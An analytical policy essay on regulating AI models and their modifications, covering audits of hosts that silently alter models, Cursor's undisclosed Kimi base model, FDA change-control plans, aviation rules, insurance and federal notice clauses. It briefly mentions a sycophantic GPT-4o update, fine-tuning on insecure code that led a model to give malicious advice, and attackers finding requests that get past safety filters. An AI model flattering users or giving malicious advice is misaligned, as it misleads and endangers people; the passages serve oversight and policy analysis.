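The similarity of two answers is the share of positions where they have the same character or token. Suppose the average similarity is 0.12 within the reference answers, 0.14 within the host's and 0.10 between the two groups. The distance between the groups is then 0.12 + 0.14 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.06. If both sources ran the same model, the distance would be close to zero.

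To check whether a distance of 0.06 could be due to chance, an auditor can mix all the answers, split them at random into two new groups and recalculate the distance. After a thousand repetitions, the p-value is the share of random splits with a distance of at least 0.06. In trials with known changes, such as quantisation, the test detected the change in a median of 77.4 percent of cases, using about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. It could also detect fine-tuning on code from the way a model continued Wikipedia articles, which fits the later finding that narrow training can have broad effects.

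In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 combinations of host and model, covering nine hosts and four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven of the combinations differed from Meta's published weights. The researchers had set the test's false alarm rate to at most about 1%, so chance could explain very few of these differences. One host, Perplexity, failed every test. Its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

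Only two of the nine hosts disclosed using techniques that could change the answers. Together.ai disclosed quantisation and still passed every test, so a disclosed change can be too small to detect. Hosts can also make large changes without disclosing them. (The paper states that Liang co-founded Together.ai.) A failed test doesn't prove that a host's version is worse. On programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance and the difference in accuracy.

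### Newer audits

Chauvin and colleagues made this kind of monitoring much cheaper. Some APIs return the probabilities of a model's most likely next tokens. The researchers sent each service the letter "x" every hour, asked for one token and recorded these probabilities. They compared each day's averages with the next day's. In laboratory trials, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

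Researchers monitored 189 services from ten companies for more than four months and found 37 probable changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services. At the average rate for all companies, OpenAI would have had about six, so its record is unlikely to be luck. When the researchers asked some of the hosts about earlier changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

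The method has limits. Only 23 percent of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned the probabilities. The method also can't tell whether a change comes from new weights or new chips. It would probably have missed the change to Claude Opus 5.5, because the letter "x" shouldn't trigger a biology filter. Checking for changes in both weights and safeguards therefore takes at least two kinds of test.

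Other recent audits have also struggled to find the cause of a difference. *DiFR* (2025) sent 2,000 prompts to five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with randomness switched off. The hosts' results varied substantially, but the cause could have been heavy quantisation or simply a different chat template. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tried to detect hosts that secretly use four-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones. It succeeded with only some prompts and models, and detection was easier with larger models.

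A host may also change its behaviour only some of the time. *Ventor-QTest* distinguishes persistent differences from intermittent ones, and also considers hosts that substitute another model or route requests adaptively. If a host used a compressed version of a model only at busy times, an audit at a quiet time could miss it.

Unofficial resellers are a more extreme case. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied services that claim to resell models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer them. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers. They checked 24 models across three of the services by comparing their answers with those of known models, and 11 failed. On a test of medical knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through Google and about 37 percent through the resellers. The check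 is probabilistic and doesn't prove which models the resellers were running, but readers of those 187 papers have reason to ask which model produced the results.

A host can compress a model without triggering a compute threshold, yet the customer may get noticeably different answers under the same name. Hosts already know how many bits per weight they use, how long a conversation can be and when they last changed their software, so publishing these details would take very little effort. Auditors could then concentrate on checking their accuracy.

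### Composer 2 and its Chinese base model

In March 2026, Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, released a model called Composer 2. It scored 61.3 on Cursor's own coding benchmark, compared with 44.2 for its predecessor. In its launch materials, Cursor presented Composer 2 as a new Cursor model and didn't mention that it was built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed this after users raised the question. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Moonshot said that Cursor had used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership.

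If Cursor had named the base model, a customer that had already tested Kimi K2.5 could have looked for the same weaknesses in Composer 2. An organisation that restricts the use of Chinese models, whether or not its reasons are good, could have checked whether its restrictions applied. Buyers also couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from Cursor's own training and how much from a better starting point.

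Cursor has given a rough division of the work. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, attributed about a quarter of the pre-training to the base model. Robinson's own post referred to a quarter of the compute spent on the final model, which is the more useful figure here. If Moonshot's share was 25 percent, Cursor's was 75 percent, or three times the base model's compute:

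0.75 / 0.25 = 3

That is nine times the threshold in the EU's one-third rule. Cursor would be below the threshold only if its share of the total were under 25 percent, so the estimate would have to be very wrong to change the result. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it would therefore count as the provider of a modified model.

The European Commission wrote the rule mainly with future modifications in mind, but eight months later a company had apparently exceeded the threshold by a wide margin. Composer 2.5, released on 18 May, exceeded it by even more. It starts from the same Kimi weights, and Cursor's own training accounts for 85 percent of the total compute, according to *Model Drop* (2026). That is 5.7 times the base model's compute, or 17 times the threshold.

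Composer 2 may even belong in the EU's upper tier. Its total compute is about four times that of its base model, Kimi K2.5, so it would exceed 10^25 FLOP if the base model took more than 2.5 × 10^24. Composer 2.5, which has the same base, uses 32 billion parameters for each token, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. By the Commission's formula, 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP would train such a model on about 13 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a leading model. If Composer 2 did exceed the threshold, Cursor would have had the upper tier's additional duties. The calculation is uncertain because Robinson's percentage is rounded and may be based on a different way of counting compute from the Commission's.

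Kimi K2.5's licence requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Cursor's separate agreement may have changed that condition, but licences are a simple way for developers of open-weight models to require attribution. The requirement works only if the developer finds out that its model is being used and wants to enforce the terms. The Composer case doesn't show how often companies leave out a base model, since it became public only because users noticed.

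### Three ways to regulate downstream modifiers

Composer 2 came from a well-funded company that did a great deal of training, but most downstream modifiers are much smaller. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three ways of dealing with them. The paper also covers firms that improve a model by connecting it to tools without changing its weights.

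The first option is to put duties on the modifier. A regulator could require it to test for new dangerous abilities, add safeguards if it finds any, and report incidents. This puts responsibility on the firm that knows what it changed. The main objection is that modifiers range from individuals to large companies, so a single set of rules could burden thousands of harmless projects. Modifiers may also know too little about the original model to assess the risks properly. Narrower criteria could limit the burden, but a compute threshold that covers Cursor would still miss low-compute changes that remove a model's refusals.

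Regulators could instead make the original developer responsible for reducing the risks of later modifications, for instance by limiting which changes customers can make. There are far fewer original developers than firms that modify their models, and they usually have more money and expertise. But they can't foresee every modification, and if their precautions fail, the regulator may have no power over the firm that caused the problem. Developers might also protect themselves by banning useful changes. The approach suits fine-tuning through an API much better than it suits downloaded weights, because an API lets the developer inspect the training data and refuse a job.

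The third option is to add no new duties and rely on voluntary guidance, or on clearer rules about when a modifier must pay for harm it causes. This keeps regulation narrow and would help firms that want to behave responsibly. But it may not be enough, because a firm that wants to hide its base model or remove safeguards can ignore the guidance. Liability also applies only after someone has been harmed and can show who was responsible, which is difficult if nobody knows who modified the model.

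Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance and including modification risks in any rules for original developers. They would add duties for firms that modify models only where those firms can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. That limit is sensible for expensive duties such as testing for dangerous abilities. A duty to disclose could reasonably apply more widely, because a modifier needs only a few minutes to name the base model, describe the further training and say whether it retested the safeguards.

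## Medical devices and aircraft: older rules that join classes to changes

For decades, makers of medical devices and aircraft have had to justify changes to their products. In both industries, a regulator approves a specific design, and the maker must decide whether each later change needs another approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has adapted its rules to devices whose makers retrain the AI after sale.

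### Three classes of medical device

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk:

- Class I covers simple products such as tongue depressors. Makers follow general rules on labelling and manufacturing, and most can start selling without a review.
- Class II includes most software that reads medical scans. Makers must also meet "special controls", such as particular performance tests. They usually need 510(k) clearance, for which they show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate.
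- Class III covers devices such as pacemakers, whose failure could kill. Makers need premarket approval, which requires evidence that this particular device is safe and effective.

A new kind of device without a predicate can enter Class I or II by a route called De Novo. Whether software counts as a device depends on what its maker intends it for. A program sold to diagnose pneumonia is a device, but a general chatbot normally isn't, even if people ask it about their symptoms.

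The rules on changes also differ between the classes. The maker of a cleared device needs a new 510(k) for a major change in intended use, or for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker of a device with premarket approval generally needs a supplement to that approval for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even if the effect is small. Makers record lesser changes in their own files, and makers of devices with premarket approval also report them to the FDA periodically.

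The riskier the device, the smaller the change that needs a review. The EU's one-third rule, by contrast, applies the same fraction to both tiers. Device makers judge for themselves, at least initially, whether a change is significant, much as AI developers do under California's SB 53. But device makers all apply the same legal definition, whereas each developer under SB 53 writes its own.

### Approving changes in advance

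Each retraining can change a device's accuracy enough to require a new submission. GE applied on 30 October 2025 to sell software that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays, and FDA cleared it on 14 April 2026, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record. If every update took five and a half months to clear, a company could release only about two a year.

In December 2022, Congress let makers get changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The agency explains how to write one in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025. The guidance isn't binding, but the law behind it is. A plan has three parts:

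- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the results that the new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The FDA reviews the plan with the device. The maker can then make the listed changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol. If a new version fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must record the result and must not release that version. A maker that departs from the plan may be selling the device illegally, and the agency can have the device seized.

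The agency wants makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. Suppose a patient monitor originally detects 95 percent of emergencies, and its plan lets that figure fall by up to 2 points in exchange for fewer false alarms. If three updates each lose 1 point, each is acceptable compared with the version before it. But the third fails because it detects only 92 percent, 3 points below the original. The same rule would stop small losses from accumulating in a language model.

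### A feeding-tube tool and its plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a tool much like GE's. It reads chest X-rays of hospital patients and moves images that probably show a misplaced feeding tube up the radiologist's queue. The maker has validated it only for certain X-ray machines. Under its plan, the maker may retrain the model to catch more misplaced tubes and make the tool work with additional machines.

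Suppose the original tool catches 90 percent of misplaced tubes, and the plan requires the 95 percent confidence interval for the new version to lie above 90 percent. If the retrained tool catches 95 of 100 misplaced tubes, the interval runs from about 89 to 98 percent, so it fails. If it catches 190 of 200, the interval runs from about 91 to 97 percent, so it passes with the same score. The plan therefore needs to fix the number of X-rays in advance, or the maker could keep adding X-rays until the tool happened to pass.

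For the additional machines, the maker must show that the tool performs as well as it does on the old ones. If it passes, the maker updates the label, documents the change and releases the new version. But if the maker also trains the tool to detect collapsed lungs, it needs a new submission because the plan didn't include that function. This is true even if the new function uses the same X-rays and is just as accurate.

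The agency's other examples draw similar lines.

| Device | Change allowed by the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Running on more smartphones with suitable cameras | Using a thermal camera, or offering the software to patients |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for a particular group of patients | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
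| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Claiming that it can now predict an emergency before it starts |

The maker could offer the skin-lesion software to patients without changing the model, but patients may misread an answer that a doctor would question. Few AI schemes treat a change of users this seriously, although it can matter as much as retraining. The patient monitor example shows that even a narrow model can gain an ability nobody planned. Its maker needs a new submission because it wants to advertise the ability. With a general-purpose model, an unplanned ability to write malware would matter whether or not the developer advertised it.

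Makers have used these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity. The developers also had to keep each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and to show that the new version did no worse for particular groups of patients.

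### What users learn about a change

The FDA recommends that the label state that the device has a plan and that updates may change how it performs. After an update, the label should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. It shouldn't mention planned changes the maker hasn't made yet, because users might think the device already includes them. Many devices also carry a unique identifier, which must change with a new version or model. Hospitals can therefore tell two versions apart, whereas customers of a language model often can't do so from the model's name.

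Few AI devices have change control plans so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for only 43 of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024 alone, or 16.7 percent. Both could be right only if about two thirds of the 43 plans came in 2024, so the studies probably counted devices or plans differently.

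The public descriptions of these plans are also incomplete. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 90 percent of the descriptions listed the planned changes, but only 74 percent explained how the maker would notify users. Of those that did, 70 percent relied on changes to the label or instructions, and 30 percent on contacting users directly. A radiologist who has used a tool for two years may not reread its label. These figures describe what makers promised, which may differ from what users received.

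A device can get worse without any update, for example if a hospital starts treating different kinds of patients. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events misses such gradual declines because makers don't have to report them. Authorised devices also vary widely in reliability. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) cites a study of 950 AI devices in which 60 accounted for 182 recall events. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, so the period just after release deserves particular attention.

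### Minor and major changes to aircraft

An aircraft's type certificate shows that its design meets the safety standards. Under US rules, a change to that design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness, and major otherwise. A manufacturer can approve minor changes by a method it has agreed with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). For a major change, it must give the FAA evidence that the altered aircraft still meets the standards.

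The manufacturer can have its certificate amended to include a major change, but any other company needs a supplemental type certificate. Williams and colleagues give the example of a firm that adds winglets, upturned wingtips that save fuel, to an existing aircraft. The firm must test how the whole aircraft flies with them, because even winglets without defects could overload the wing. If a change is so extensive that the regulator would have to check almost the entire design again, the aircraft needs a new type certificate.

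Under the aviation rules, whether a change is major depends on its effect, however little work it took. A mechanic can weaken an aircraft in a few minutes by drilling a hole in the wrong part of the fuselage. The EU's one-third rule, by contrast, is based on the amount of work. The aviation rules also define a major change the same way for manufacturers and outside firms.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this system can fail. The FAA approved it in 2017 by amending a certificate from the 1960s. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and had left it out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes killed 346 people. Even an experienced regulator can misjudge a change if it relies on the manufacturer's account, and the people who operate the product may never hear of the change.

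### What would carry over to general-purpose models

The main advantage of a change control plan is that the maker commits itself before seeing the results. If OpenAI had promised to withhold any update that failed a test for flattery, it would have had less room to overrule its testers on the GPT-4o update in April 2025. Customers would know which changes to expect, and regulators could concentrate on changes outside the plan. The EU's AI Act already lets makers of high-risk systems declare some changes in advance.

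An approach like supplemental certificates could also work for downstream modifiers. Williams and colleagues sketch a scheme that would apply only to modifications of models already under regulation. A firm would have to register if it knowingly made a significant change to a model's safeguards, or had other reasons to think it might have created an unacceptable risk. It would then have to show that the risk was acceptable or reduce it. Heavy use of compute would be one warning sign, perhaps 10 percent of the threshold for regulating the original model. With the EU's upper threshold, that would be 10^24 FLOP, far less than the one-third rule allows for most models in the upper tier. The safeguards test is more important because it doesn't depend on compute.

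The biggest obstacle is that a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The feeding-tube tool can make two basic mistakes, missing a misplaced tube or flagging a correctly placed one, and its maker can measure both. People might use the same language model to write a contract and to discuss a teenager's depression, and no set of tests covers everything they will ask of it. A device plan must also keep the device within its intended use. That limit would exclude very little for a model sold for every purpose, because almost any new ability would fall within it.

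The effects of retraining are also hard to bound in advance. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a few specific changes that the maker can test. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code was a specific change, and a developer could easily have tested whether the model wrote worse code, but would have had much less reason to check whether it also gave malicious advice about unrelated subjects. For a new round of general training, the developer may not even know which abilities will improve. A plan for such training would either be too vague to mean much or omit many of its effects.

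These objections are strong against a plan that covers everything a developer might do to a model, but weaker against a plan that covers only a few narrow changes. Filter updates suit such a plan because they don't change the model's weights and often concern one subject. A developer could declare that it will adjust its biology filter to reduce false alarms, provided that the product still refuses at least 98 percent of a fixed set of dangerous requests. It would also promise to announce each change on the day it takes effect.

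SecureBio's measurements show how such a limit might work. The looser filter on Claude Opus 5.5 would have passed, since the product still refused nearly all the dangerous requests. If Grok 4.7's plan had allowed refusals to drop by no more than 2 points, the change to its filter would have failed, and xAI would have had to keep the old filter or ask for a new review.

A filter needs tougher tests than an X-ray tool because attackers try to get past it. A developer could tune its filter to a fixed list of requests while attackers found others that got through. The plan should therefore include new attempts by outside testers to get past the filter, especially before the developer loosens it. Tightening a filter is usually urgent and less dangerous, so the developer could do that at once and test for false alarms afterwards.

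No US agency has the power to approve such plans for general-purpose models, and the low use of them by device makers suggests that few developers would volunteer for them. But a large developer in California could already commit to a plan for its filters by including it in its published safety framework.

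## What tiers make predictable and what they hide

Device and aviation regulators decide how closely to review a change mainly by its possible effect on safety. Few AI schemes do this, and they differ on most other points too.

| Scheme | What puts a model or product in a tier | What counts as a change | Who hears about it | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compute above 10^25 FLOP, or designation | For outside firms, more than a third of the original compute; for Code signatories, anything that undermines the risk assessment | AI Office; firms that build on the model | Small fine-tunes; large differences in ability |
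| Proposed behavioural test | No tiers of its own | A large enough difference in test results | Not specified | Changes in what a model tends to do |
| California's SB 53 | Compute above 10^26 FLOP; developer's revenue | Whatever the large developer defines as substantial | The public | Differences between those definitions |
| US federal framework | A classified cyber test | No published rule | Government, if the developer volunteers | The threshold; whether safeguards were on |
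| Developers' own levels | Tested capability | Varies by company | Mainly readers of system cards | Standard of proof |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's tests of the model without its safeguards | New weights or different safeguards | Customers and readers of the system card | What each product refuses |
| Model names and hosts | No tier; buyers rely on the name | Whatever the company announces | Customers, at the company's discretion | Filters, compression, base models |
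| Medical devices | Intended use and risk | A possible effect on safety or effectiveness | FDA; users, through the label | Gradual decline in use |
| Aircraft | Approval of one design | An appreciable effect on airworthiness | FAA, for major changes | Whatever the manufacturer omits |

Ordinary customers of a language model mostly hear what its developer or host chooses to tell them.

### How much a label explains

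Within-tier variation means the differences among models that carry the same label. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, gives a way to measure it:

total variance = variance between tiers + variance within tiers

The part between tiers is what the variance across models would be if each model's risk equaled its tier's average. The part within tiers is the average squared difference between each model's risk and its tier's average.

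Suppose the lower tier has three models with expected damages of $1 million, $2 million and $3 million a year, and the upper tier has three with $4 million, $8 million and $12 million. The average is $5 million across all six models, $2 million in the lower tier and $8 million in the upper tier.

- Total: (16 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 9 + 49) / 6 ≈ 14.7
- Between tiers: (3 × 9 + 3 × 9) / 6 = 9
- Within tiers: (1 + 0 + 1 + 16 + 0 + 16) / 6 ≈ 5.7

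The label therefore explains 9 / 14.7, or 61 percent, of the variance. The upper tier accounts for 94 percent of the rest. Guessing a tier's average gives an error of at most 1 for a lower-tier model, but as much as 4 for an upper-tier model. A top tier with no ceiling is likely to have this problem, because it includes every new model, however far ahead of the others it is.

An insurer that sees only the label would charge every upper-tier model 8, leaving aside its own costs and profit. The firm whose model has an expected loss of 4 would pay twice that amount. If it knows this and declines the policy, the average expected loss of the remaining two models rises to 10. At that price the firm at 8 would also overpay, and if it leaves too, only the most dangerous model is still insured. Economists call this adverse selection.

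The process may stop earlier, because firms will pay more than their expected loss to avoid a ruinous year. If each firm would pay up to one and a half times its expected loss, the firm with an expected loss of 4 would pay at most 6 and would still leave. The firm at 8 would pay up to 12, so it would accept a premium of 10, and only the safest model in the tier would be uninsured.

Real tiers can contain much larger differences. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-4, from 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, from 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, more than 270 times as long. Both probably fall in the EU's upper tier. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold. No compute estimate for Mythos Preview seems to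 be public, so its place in the tier is an assumption, though the Commission could also designate it based on its abilities.

A time horizon measures ability, so a model with 270 times the horizon isn't necessarily 270 times as dangerous. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the true ratio could be much higher. Safeguards also differ between models. In SecureBio's tests in May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused less than half as many dangerous biology requests as Claude Opus 4.8.

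### Why certifiers use coarse grades

A regulator that has tested a model could publish the model's score instead of assigning it a tier. Economists have studied a similar choice by companies that certify the quality of goods. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that under some conditions a certifier with a monopoly does best by revealing only whether quality passes a minimum standard. It can still keep a large share of the gains from trade. Competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

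That result is a reason not to rely on a single official label without supporting information, but it depends on what buyers already know. Guerra (2001), in *Certification Disclosure and Informational Efficiency*, found that even a monopoly certifier has reason to publish several ranked levels if buyers have rough estimates of their own. Buyers of AI models often have such estimates because they can try a product before they commit to it.

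The public can also learn more from coarse grades than from exact ones. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) argue that exact scores discourage sellers of middling quality from applying for a grade, and that the information gained from more applicants can outweigh the loss of detail.

A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose the quality of safeguards is spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay according to the quality they expect, and certification costs a developer the equivalent of 40 points. With exact scores, only developers above 80 apply. Those below 80 average 40, so buyers assume a quality of 40 for any developer that stays out. A developer at 80 would net 80 − 40 = 40 by applying, the same as by staying out, and a developer at 60 would net only 20.

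With a single pass mark at 50, certified developers average 75 and the others 25. Certification is worth the 50-point difference and costs 40, so everyone above 50 applies. Pass-fail grading leaves buyers with an average variance of about 208, compared with 427 under exact scoring. But if certification cost only 20 points, exact scores would leave buyers with less uncertainty than this pass mark.

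The example suits a voluntary award for good safeguards better than a legal tier for dangerous models. Developers want an award but usually want to avoid the upper legal tier, and the EU and California make participation compulsory. The US federal framework is voluntary, but a "covered" label may delay a release, so a coarse threshold wouldn't attract developers in the same way.

The risk of bribery gives certifiers another reason to be imprecise. Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, find that less precise certificates limit the bribes that sellers can offer. A certifier that cares enough about its future reputation to resist bribes profits most from full disclosure. If an AI assessor gets most of its income from a few large developers, a simple pass might therefore be more credible than a precise score.

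None of this justifies letting developers set easy tests for themselves. *Test Design*, another economic analysis of certification, finds that simple pass-fail tests tend to prevail when sellers choose what information to provide. An official acting for the public could improve the result by raising the standard. This supports outside review of the thresholds and definitions that California lets large developers set.

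Camboni and Carnehl study tests that combine inputs, such as effort, with outputs, such as results. In their best pass-fail test, a person passes with either very good results or adequate results plus enough input. The EU's upper tier has a similar structure. A model can enter it because of high ability alone, or because its compute exceeds the threshold and its developer can't show that it is less capable than the leading models. Camboni and Carnehl designed their test to motivate effort, whereas the EU isn't trying to encourage large training runs, but the comparison suggests that combining two imperfect measures can be better than choosing one.

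### When tiers make supply predictable

Supporters of tiers often say that clear classes let companies plan. To plan, a buyer needs to know whether and when it will be able to use a model, and on what terms. That requires a public criterion for assigning tiers, a tier assigned before the buyer commits, and notice of later changes to either the model or the rules. Rule changes matter because a new version of a policy can attach different duties to the same tier.

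| Scheme | Public criterion | Tier known before buyers commit | Notice to buyers of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU upper tier | Yes | Usually, but designation can come later | Updated documents for firms that build on the model |
| California | Yes | Yes | Public reports on changes the developer considers substantial |
| US federal framework | No | Developers can ask, buyers can't | None known |
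| Developers' own levels | Yes, with much room for judgement | Usually by release | Uneven |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | No, it came three days after launch | None |
| Model names and hosts | None | No tier, though a snapshot fixes the version | Retirement notices; little on filters or compression |
| Medical devices | Yes | Yes | Updated labels, which users may not reread |
| Aircraft | Yes | Yes | Usually, but the 737 MAX pilots' manual left out vital software |

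The proposed behavioural test can't meet the first condition until a regulator chooses a threshold.

Medical device rules come closest to meeting all three conditions. The EU and California do well on the first two, but their notices don't reliably reach the people who use a product every day. The export order failed completely, since no buyer could have predicted from a published tier that Fable 5 would be unavailable for 19 days.

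The claim about supply is true of some tiers, mainly those that sort models by facts known in advance, such as compute. The result of a capability test can surprise buyers. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, two days before it began to release the model, and buyers couldn't have predicted the rating months earlier from the definition of Critical.

Even a scheme that met all three conditions would mainly predict whether a company could sell a model. A hospital also needs to know whether the model will still summarise patient records correctly after an update, and no current tier covers that.

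### What insurers use in place of tiers

Insurers could use a reliable risk label to set premiums, but there is no sign that they use the EU's tiers, California's classes or developers' own levels this way. Many treat generative AI as a single class and exclude it. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three standard forms that stop parts of a company's general liability policy from covering claims arising from generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026.

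Insurers that do sell AI cover tend to assess each product individually. Bloomberg Law reports that some policies cover only a model listed in the policy, and only for the use the customer stated. Others exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain, which could rule out most large language models. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often simulate a system's use to estimate its error rate, which amounts to an audit.

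This pattern fits the adverse-selection example, since an insurer that can't rely on a broad label has good reason to refuse the whole class or test each model. But insurers also have little loss history, and a better label wouldn't solve that.

Naming a model in an insurance policy raises the question of when an update makes it a different model. GPT-4o users encountered three configurations in less than a week in April 2025. If a policy had listed only "GPT-4o", the insurer and the customer could have disagreed about whether it covered all three. Listing a dated snapshot would specify which weights the policy covers, but not which filters.

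Underwriters also ask for model cards and evaluation results, as David Halbreich of the law firm Reed Smith describes in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). What a company tells an underwriter can become a warranty, which the insurer may later use to deny a claim. A company might truthfully report in January that the model it uses refuses 90 percent of dangerous requests, then face a dispute in June because the model's developer loosened a filter without telling the company.

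Slow changes to a model also complicate insurance claims. Liability policies for directors and professional services usually cover claims made during the policy period, and some exclude conduct before a certain date. If a model gets worse over eight months, it may be hard to say when the problem began. The specialist insurer CFC (2026) says its updated policies will address model drift, but a customer would still need evidence of when the model's performance changed.

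A risk label also doesn't show how many firms depend on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim. The insurer expects to pay $10 million whether the claims are independent or all come from one shared failure. But the standard deviation is about $3.1 million if the claims are independent and about $99.5 million if one failure hits every firm at once, because the insurer then has a 1 percent chance of paying $1 billion.

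In *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article in aicentral, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but he worries about a failure that affects many customers at once. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* likewise lists dependence on model providers and their updates as a source of risk. An insurer that thought it was covering two unrelated coding tools would want to know if both used Kimi K2.5, as Cursor's Composer 2 did. The name of the base model may be more useful to that insurer than its tier.

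The insurance market cannot yet cover the largest risks. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

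### Notice rules in federal purchasing

The US government now requires some of its suppliers to report changes to their models, whatever the model's tier. A new contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, took effect on 19 October 2026. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause applies if a language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of it. A small model that summarises an agency's letters is subject to the same notice rules as a frontier model.

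The clause sets different deadlines for different changes:

- A contractor must give 30 days' written notice before a material change such as adding or replacing a language model.
- If a model's provider announces that it will retire the model, the contractor must pass this on within five business days.
- The contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that significantly weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes the answers worse.

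Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) gives the first two deadlines, and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* gives the third.

This is better for customers than most of the AI rules in the comparison because it covers filters as well as weights and doesn't depend on compute. A drop in refusals like the one SecureBio measured in Grok 4.7 would probably require a report if an agency were using the affected product. A tightened filter might not require one unless it also made the product perform worse at its intended task.

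Contractors may have trouble complying because many resell or build on someone else's model. Suppose an agency buys a product based on Fable 5, and Anthropic starts sending flagged requests to a newer Opus model. That may count as replacing a language model, but the contractor could give 30 days' notice only if Anthropic had told it at least that far in advance. Legal 500 advises contractors to put these duties into their own supplier agreements. A large contractor can probably negotiate such terms, but a small one may have to accept the developer's standard contract.

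Notice also doesn't give an agency time to adapt if the old model is no longer available. A June draft asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new models side by side for 30 days after a major new version and 15 after a minor one, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. The final clause requires best efforts to provide the successor when a provider retires a model, Legal 500 reports. An overlap would be more useful, because the agency could run the same documents through both versions before it switched.

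The clause does sort models by how much their developers publish. FedScoop explains that contractors needn't pass the clause's foreign-control requirements on to suppliers of fully open models, whose code, data and weights are all public. The exception doesn't cover models with only their weights published. The distinction reflects how thoroughly outsiders can inspect a model, which may matter to a government buyer but has little to do with how dangerous the model is.

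GSA can change all this fairly easily because the clause is a temporary departure from the agency's normal regulations. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that formal rulemaking will follow.

### More tiers and better boundaries

Dividing a broad tier reduces the differences inside it, but moving an existing boundary can help nearly as much without adding a tier. In the example of six models, adding a boundary at 10 would separate the model at 12 from those at 4 and 8, raising the share of variance explained by the label from 61 to 89 percent. Moving the original boundary from between 3 and 4 to between 4 and 8 would instead raise it to 85 percent. Regulators should therefore check whether a boundary is in the right place before they add another.

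Every boundary also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. If the upper tier's duties cost $5 million and a little more training would bring in only $3 million, the developer will stop early. This does no harm if the model is less dangerous as a result, but it is a problem if the developer gets the same ability by a method the rule doesn't count, such as training on a stronger model's outputs.

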